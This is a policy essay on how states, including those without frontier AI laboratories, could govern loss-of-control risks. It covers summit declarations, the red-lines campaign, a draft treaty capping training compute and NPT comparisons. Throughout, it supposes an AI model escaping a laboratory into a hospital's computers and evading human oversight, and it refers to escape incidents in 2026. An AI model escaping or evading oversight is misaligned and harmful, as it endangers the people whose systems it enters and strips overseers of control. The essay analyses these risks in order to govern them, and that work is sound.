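The states' signing records do not closely match their national policies. Vietnam signed none of the texts, yet its AI law makes human control of AI systems a principle. President Putin's remark about cunning agents is more explicit than anything in the one summit text his government endorsed. China did not sign the Seoul statement but named loss of control in its own framework the following year. A missing signature may reflect a quarrel with the host, a late invitation or an absent minister, so it is weak evidence that a government rejects the wording.

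### What a signature commits a state to

None of these texts is legally binding, and a state that broke one would face criticism at most, but some are more demanding than others.

- **Bletchley.** Signatories agreed to cooperate on understanding frontier risks, to develop national policies based on risk and to support an international research network.
- **Seoul (ministers).** Signatories recognised that they have a role in setting up frameworks for frontier models in their own jurisdictions and in promoting credible outside evaluations. They planned to work on thresholds for severe risk.
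- **Paris.** Signatories promised to keep working on disinformation and transparency, and to start the UN panel and Dialogue.
- **New Delhi.** Signatories mostly took note of voluntary platforms and principles, which they remain free to ignore.
- **BRICS.** Members backed wider access to AI and, in Rio, a leading role for the United Nations in governing it.
- **San Francisco.** Members agreed to cooperate on the supplies that AI depends on.

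The Seoul statement is the most demanding, but mainly for states with frontier developers. Rwanda's role in managing the risks of frontier models in its own jurisdiction involves little work for now, while that of the United States, which also signed, could involve a great deal.

Indonesia and the United States both signed the Seoul statement. If a model escaped from a Californian laboratory into the computers of a hospital in Jakarta, Indonesian diplomats could remind Washington that it had recognised the danger of models evading human oversight, but they would find it harder to point to a broken promise. The statement refers to frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" models, and a model still under test may be neither. One of the two models in the OpenAI case was unreleased. The sentence on outside evaluations is more useful because it covers any frontier model developed in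 a signatory's jurisdiction that could pose severe risks. But it only concerns "promoting" evaluations, and nothing in the statement requires a government or a company to tell the hospital about the escape.

If the laboratory were in Shanghai, Indonesia would have to rely on the Bletchley declaration, in which China agreed that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. Indonesia could also raise the matter within BRICS. If the laboratory were in Moscow, the diplomats would have no summit text on control signed by Russia to cite, and might do better to quote Putin's speech.

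## What an agreement would ask of states without frontier laboratories

A summit declaration on AI requires very little of a country like Chile or Rwanda. Researchers, campaigners and governments have proposed international agreements that would require more. Governments could agree on shared principles, draw red lines (things that no AI system may do or that nobody may use AI to do), or limit the training of new models and send inspectors to check compliance. Alternatively, countries outside the United States and China could agree on rules among themselves and press the two powers to accept them.

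The obligations of a state with no frontier laboratory would vary widely with the type of agreement. Shared principles might require it only to name a contact official, while a limit on training could require it to let foreign inspectors into its universities' computer rooms.

### Shared principles

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

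A state without a laboratory would have little to test, but it could help respond to incidents. It would name a contact point, probably its existing computer emergency team, and report what its hospitals and banks found after an intrusion, and in return it would receive warnings. If a model escaped from a laboratory in California into a hospital's computers in Manila, the American contact could tell the Philippine one which model it was and how to recognise it. The hospital might then disconnect its patient records in time to protect them.

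Principles are weak because nobody enforces them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a text that six countries and ten companies signed in November. The signatories promised to provide shutdown mechanisms and share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text was too weak.

### Red lines

CeSIA and The Future Society, another non-profit, manage a more demanding proposal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025). It urged governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which joined the Seoul commitments as Zhipu AI, also signed.

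The organisers do not endorse particular red lines, but they give examples, some of which would affect governments more than laboratories.

| Possible red line | Who would have to change in a state without a frontier laboratory |
|---|---|
| No delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI | The armed forces of nuclear states, such as Russia and India |
| No killing by weapons without meaningful human control | The armed forces |
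| No social scoring or mass surveillance | The police and other public bodies |
| No AI that copies or significantly improves itself without explicit human authorisation | Very few developers, for now |
| No AI that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of it | Very few developers, and anyone who releases a capable open model |

The last two address loss of control directly and would require almost nothing of most of these states. The others would limit what governments themselves do. A diplomat who wanted broad support for rules on loss of control should negotiate those rules separately, because a government might reject the whole package to protect its surveillance cameras.

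Open models are the exception. Nobody can recall them once they are released, so a strict reading of the last red line would rule out releasing the most capable ones. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and many African developers would object to that. Negotiators could reduce the conflict by applying the rule only to models that fail a test for evading control.

Each state would also have to write the red lines into its own law, with a regulator to license advanced systems, audit them and punish violations. These rules would matter even in a country with no such systems to license, because a company that could not run a dangerous experiment in Europe might rent servers in a country without rules. The state hosting the servers would have to refuse to allow the experiment.

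The organisers hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February, but the declaration contains none. With less than a month left in 2026, governments had still not reached the agreement the organisers wanted. Representatives from Brazil, India, Singapore and Japan did at least take part in the campaign's workshops, and loss of control was one of six dangers raised at every one.

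### Limits on training

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The halt could last for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium based on computation.

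The newer draft would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Smaller runs would need no permission.

These limits would reach well beyond the frontier. The ban starts at a hundredth of the computation that triggers South Korea's safety duties. The Technology Innovation Institute released its Falcon 180B model, with 180 billion parameters, in 2023 after training it on 3.5 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives a total of:

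6 × (180 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>

This is nearly four times the limit. SK Telecom's model, at roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, would exceed it too. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt activities such as self-driving cars and medicine. But a government that wanted its own large general-purpose model, as Russia, India and the UAE do, would have to settle for a small one or none.

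The draft would also require each member to:

- find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it into a declared facility within 120 days
- send the technical body a register of these clusters and update it every 90 days
- give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and wait for approval
- accept continuous monitoring of the declared facilities, possibly by resident inspectors and cameras
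- admit inspectors to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year
- ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify
- refuse to supply AI chips to countries outside the treaty, unless the technical body authorises it

Sixteen H100s fit into two standard servers, so a register of clusters that size or larger would cover many universities, banks and hospitals. Rwanda could probably compile its register in a week. India's would take much more work, including a search for undeclared clusters.

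The members of an Executive Council would pay for the central organisation. This arrangement is generous to small states, but the Council would initially consist only of the United States and China. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, and together they could amend the treaty without a vote by any other state. Indonesia, for example, could join with the limit at 10<sup>24</sup>, and the two could later lower it without its consent.

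Enforcement would be the hardest part for many governments to accept. The draft starts with sanctions and visa bans but allows sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, including in countries that never joined. Members would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. India and Brazil have long insisted that only UN Security Council sanctions bind them, so it is difficult to imagine either promising in advance to accept an American air strike on a third country's data centre.

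The treaty is meant to prevent the development of much more capable models, which people might be unable to bring back under control. It would not stop accidents like those of 2026, because a laboratory could run an existing model in a badly isolated test. A hospital in Manila would therefore still need the warning system.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. For a state with few chips, a voluntary register of large clusters would be an easy way to take part in the early stages.

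### A coalition of middle powers

The red lines campaign's organisers suggest that a "coalition of the willing" could take the idea to the G7, the G20 and BRICS. They cite the treaties banning landmines (1997) and nuclear weapons (2017), which groups of smaller states negotiated even though the largest military powers refused to join.

Many countries had landmines, so the states that joined the landmine ban gave up a weapon they might have used, and together they made it less acceptable. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, so it mostly binds countries that had none. A red lines treaty without the United States and China would be more like the nuclear ban, because a country like Kenya would be promising not to build a self-replicating model that it has no means of building.

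A coalition would be more effective if it used what its members control, such as access to their markets. In a column for Business Standard, *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), Ajay Kumar proposed that India set capability thresholds, with stricter requirements for testing, oversight and deployment as systems become more capable. He compared the thresholds to the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. India would then work with countries other than the US and China on sharing information, technical verification and common safeguards, and encourage both powers to accept global principles.

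An advantage of this plan is that India could start it alone. A company that wanted Indian customers would have to show its test results, and other governments could accept India's assessment instead of paying for their own. As Kumar recognises, India would need to spend a good deal on evaluators and computing power. The thresholds would also apply mainly when a company wanted to deploy a model, so they would do less to make earlier experiments safe unless India made safe testing a condition of access to its market.

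Kumar sees two dangers in superintelligence, the technology itself and its concentration in two countries. The draft treaty's council of the United States and China might reduce the first danger, but it would worsen the second by putting the same two countries in charge of everyone else's chips.

Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged the Indian government to use the momentum of September to shape AI safety and set an example for emerging economies. The newspaper's *The true meaning of sovereign AI power* (2026) predicted that AI governance would emerge through repeated bargains over access, safety and public use. That is close to Mithun MK's idea that India should support a slowdown in return for computing power and wider access.

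The Indian government emphasises national freedom more. In September, Foreign Minister Jaishankar told the UN General Assembly that every nation had the right to shape its AI ecosystem by developing its own models, according to Webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026). This position is easy to reconcile with a duty to warn the victims of an escape, but not with a ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

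### Access in return for restraint

Both draft treaties borrow from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. The NPT recognised five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a device before 1967. All other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they could share in civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

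| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft |
|---|---|---|
| What other states give up | Nuclear weapons | Large training runs and some research |
| What inspectors see | Nuclear material and facilities | Large clusters of AI chips |
| What other states receive | Civilian nuclear technology | AI chips and the use of existing AI |
| What the leading powers promise | To negotiate on disarmament | To obey the same training limits |
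| Who supervises | An IAEA board of 35 states | The United States and China |

The draft is fairer than the NPT in one important respect, because the leading powers would also have to stop, but its supervision is much less fair. India and Brazil have both sat on the IAEA's board, but neither would have a seat on the AI council unless the United States and China agreed to add one.

Many non-nuclear states resent the NPT because the five nuclear powers it recognizes still have their weapons more than half a century later. India never joined, calling the treaty discriminatory, and tested a device in 1974. Nuclear exporters responded by forming a group to restrict the trade, but in 2008 the group exempted India, which gained access to civilian technology without giving up its weapons. An Indian negotiator could reasonably conclude that holding out works.

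Brazil refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1998, but in 1991 it and Argentina set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites. This could be a good model for AI inspections. Brazilian officials might accept Argentine inspectors in a computing centre more readily than American ones, provided the inspectors had the skills.

The UAE made a more direct trade in 2009, when it agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel in return for nuclear cooperation with the United States. Its 2025 promises on American chips follow the same pattern, so Emirati diplomats know how to accept restrictions in exchange for technology. Saudi Arabia has been reluctant to agree to the same nuclear terms, which suggests that a bargain that suits one Gulf state may not suit another.

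Access needs to be reliable as well as generous. The IAEA owns a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan that countries can buy from if a political dispute interrupts their normal supply. Participants at the AI safety summit in Barbados where Guterres spoke in November proposed a similar arrangement, in which shared regional pools of AI chips would give countries a basic level of computing power. If an international body ran the pools, members would have less reason to fear the foreign button that President Putin described. The pools would also be easier to inspect because they would be large, declared and few.

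### How chips and models differ from uranium

AI chips resemble nuclear material in that few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues note that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to produce them. A country that joined the treaty and cheated would find it hard to build a secret supply chain.

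Inspecting chips is harder than inspecting uranium. An inspector can measure how enriched uranium is to see how close it is to being usable in a bomb. A chip looks the same whether it is being used to answer patients' questions or to train a forbidden model. The draft therefore needs continuous monitoring of how people use the chips, and that monitoring could expose commercial and state secrets.

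Models differ from uranium even more, because a thief can copy a model without removing the original, and the copy fits on a few disks. Inspectors could count every chip in a country and still not know which models it had. An agreement that began after companies had released a dangerous open model would be too late to contain it, so timing matters more than it did for the NPT.

The training limit also becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. The number of years, *t*, until a model needs only a hundredth of the original computation is:

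3<sup>*t*</sup> = 100, so *t* ≈ 4.2

If the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year, then after a little over four years developers could match a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations using only 10<sup>22</sup>, the level at which monitoring begins. A year later they could do it without being monitored. The draft would address this by restricting research into better methods and letting the technical body lower the limits. The NPT has no comparable problem, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not fall at that rate.

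These differences weaken the comparison as a guide to verification. They matter less for the politics, because states would have much the same disputes over who decides, who is exempt and whether the promised benefits arrive.

### How the states voted on autonomous weapons

Votes on autonomous weapons show how governments behave when a proposed rule on human control might bind their own armed forces. The General Assembly's disarmament committee voted on its first resolution on the subject on 1 November 2023, the same day governments published the Bletchley declaration. The resolution was mild and, in practical terms, mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views and write a report.

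The committee approved the draft resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. On 22 December the full Assembly adopted it by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. India and Russia voted against it both times, Brazil voted for it, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE abstained. None of the other Gulf states opposed it or abstained.

On 2 December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to call for consultations in New York. Russia again voted against, as did Belarus and North Korea. Brazil again voted in favour, and India, which had previously voted no, did not do so this time. In November 2025 the disarmament committee backed another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the United States joined Russia in opposing it.

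India argued that the subject belonged in the weapons talks in Geneva, which include the main military powers. Those talks work by consensus, so any participant can block an agreement. On 21 November 2026 the participants promised only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Brazil had joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on firmer rules. Activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of blocking stronger language.

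India and the Gulf states would probably resist a rule on loss of control less than their votes suggest. They want to keep their options open on weapons, but they have no comparable interest in letting a Californian laboratory lose control of its model. India and the UAE accepted the Seoul language on systems that evade oversight.

Governments that would not support even a report on their weapons are unlikely to let foreigners into a military data centre. Russia would probably stay out of an agreement that covered military AI, and India and Saudi Arabia might too. But excluding military AI would let a state carry out a forbidden training run by placing it under military command. Brazil's votes are the most encouraging, although its Senate exempted defence from its AI bill, so even Brazil might ask for an exception.

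### Who could block an agreement

Some people think only the United States and China matter to an agreement on AI risks. Kommersant reported in November that the AI100 project considers rules on these risks possible only if the two countries cooperate. Before a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) noted that worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of their agenda.

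This view is clearly right about starting a halt in frontier training, because no coalition of other countries could force both governments to stop. Kumar expects neither to stop alone, for fear that the other would pull ahead.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They thought that if both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. By these estimates, a halt agreed between Washington and Beijing would soon depend on what other governments allowed on their territory.

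South Korea has the most leverage of the states outside China and the West. SK Hynix and Samsung, two of the three main producers of the fast memory in AI chips, are Korean. If Seoul refused to let inspectors track that memory, the draft treaty's system for counting new chips would have a large gap. If Seoul stopped exports to a country that broke the rules, it could hurt that country more than most diplomatic protests would.

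The Gulf states have less freedom than the size of their computing centres suggests, because they need American permission to buy the chips for them. While they rely on those chips, they could not easily host banned training against Washington's wishes. That would change if Chinese chips became a good substitute, so it makes sense to agree on terms before then. The Gulf states could also help enforce an agreement. Scher and colleagues mention the option of moving important AI hardware to third countries, where others could seize or destroy it if a treaty member withdrew. A Gulf government might welcome the business of hosting this hardware but object to the risk of becoming a target.

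India's leverage is its market of 1.45 billion people. That might be enough to get companies to report incidents and isolate their tests better, but it is unlikely to stop a company from training a model that its directors consider decisive for the whole industry. Brazil could add the leverage of its own market, but it has less to offer alone.

Russia could do more to obstruct an agreement than to help one succeed. The draft treaty suggests that members appeal to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, before using force. Russia could also refuse inspectors and host developers who wanted to avoid the rules, although it would struggle to supply them with enough advanced chips.

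The United States and China would have to start an ambitious treaty, but its survival would also depend on other states. Those states could make more modest agreements without waiting for the two powers. For example, states with large markets could require companies to warn the victims of an escaped AI system, even if Trump and Xi have settled nothing.

### Two openings in November 2026

Guterres gave countries a year to develop their framework and wanted it to include independent, credible oversight. He presented this as a way for humanity to keep control over the technology, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said summit participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She also wanted every country to be able to build, test and use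 AI on its own terms. The summit's final text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, asked governments and investors to spend more on AI capacity in the Global South.

A small state that hosts a summit on loss of control counters the complaint that only rich countries worry about it. Mottley's two requests, for access and for human control, also outline the two sides of the bargain. They would conflict if "on its own terms" meant freedom from any limit on training or testing.

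The UN route includes every country, as Guterres pointed out at the Geneva Dialogue in July, according to the United Nations. The General Assembly can also pass a resolution by majority vote, so Russia could not block one the way it can block agreement in the weapons talks. But the resolution would not bind anyone, and Guterres will not be in office to promote it after 2026, according to The Munich Eye's *Antonio Guterres urges AI risk framework within a year at Barbados summit*. His successor would have to adopt his deadline.

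A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

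The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Japan, Indonesia, South Africa and the African Union. A text they all accepted would commit Russia and South Africa, which signed neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul texts. Singapore, Kazakhstan, Kenya and the UAE are not members, so Britain would need to invite the UAE, which hosts the Gulf's largest AI campus, as a guest. Burnham would also need consensus, and the American government may resist the independent checks, since the agreement that Trump and technology executives signed in September focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

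The European Union could help both efforts. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described Brussels as looking to a global deal after the American midterm elections. By 1 December, EU ministers had called for a worldwide agreement on controlling AI development, according to *Global AI Safety Agreement Proposed in the EU* (Charter 97, 2026), a Belarusian news site's summary of a Politico report. European support brings money and a large market, but it could make the plan look like another set of Western rules unless governments from the Global South helped write it.

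The larger governments that Britain and the UN need to persuade were talking mostly about other things. Putin's conference speech, three days after Guterres's appeal, dwelt on misuse and sovereign control. On 3 December Jaishankar said that AI would reshape the global order and that national capabilities and trusted partnerships were crucial, according to Hindustan Times' *AI to reshape global order, India needs stronger capabilities, trusted partnerships* (2026). The general approach he set out for India doesn't rule out either proposal. "Trusted partnerships" could include a promise to share incident reports, but it more naturally describes the supply agreements that India has been signing.

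Incident disclosure appears in both Guterres's appeal and Burnham's plan, and it would require these governments to give up the least. South Korea, Brazil and India have adopted or proposed some form of incident reporting at home, and any of the three could propose that the Manchester Compact include a duty to warn owners when a model has entered their systems. India could also raise it in BRICS, of which the UAE is a member.
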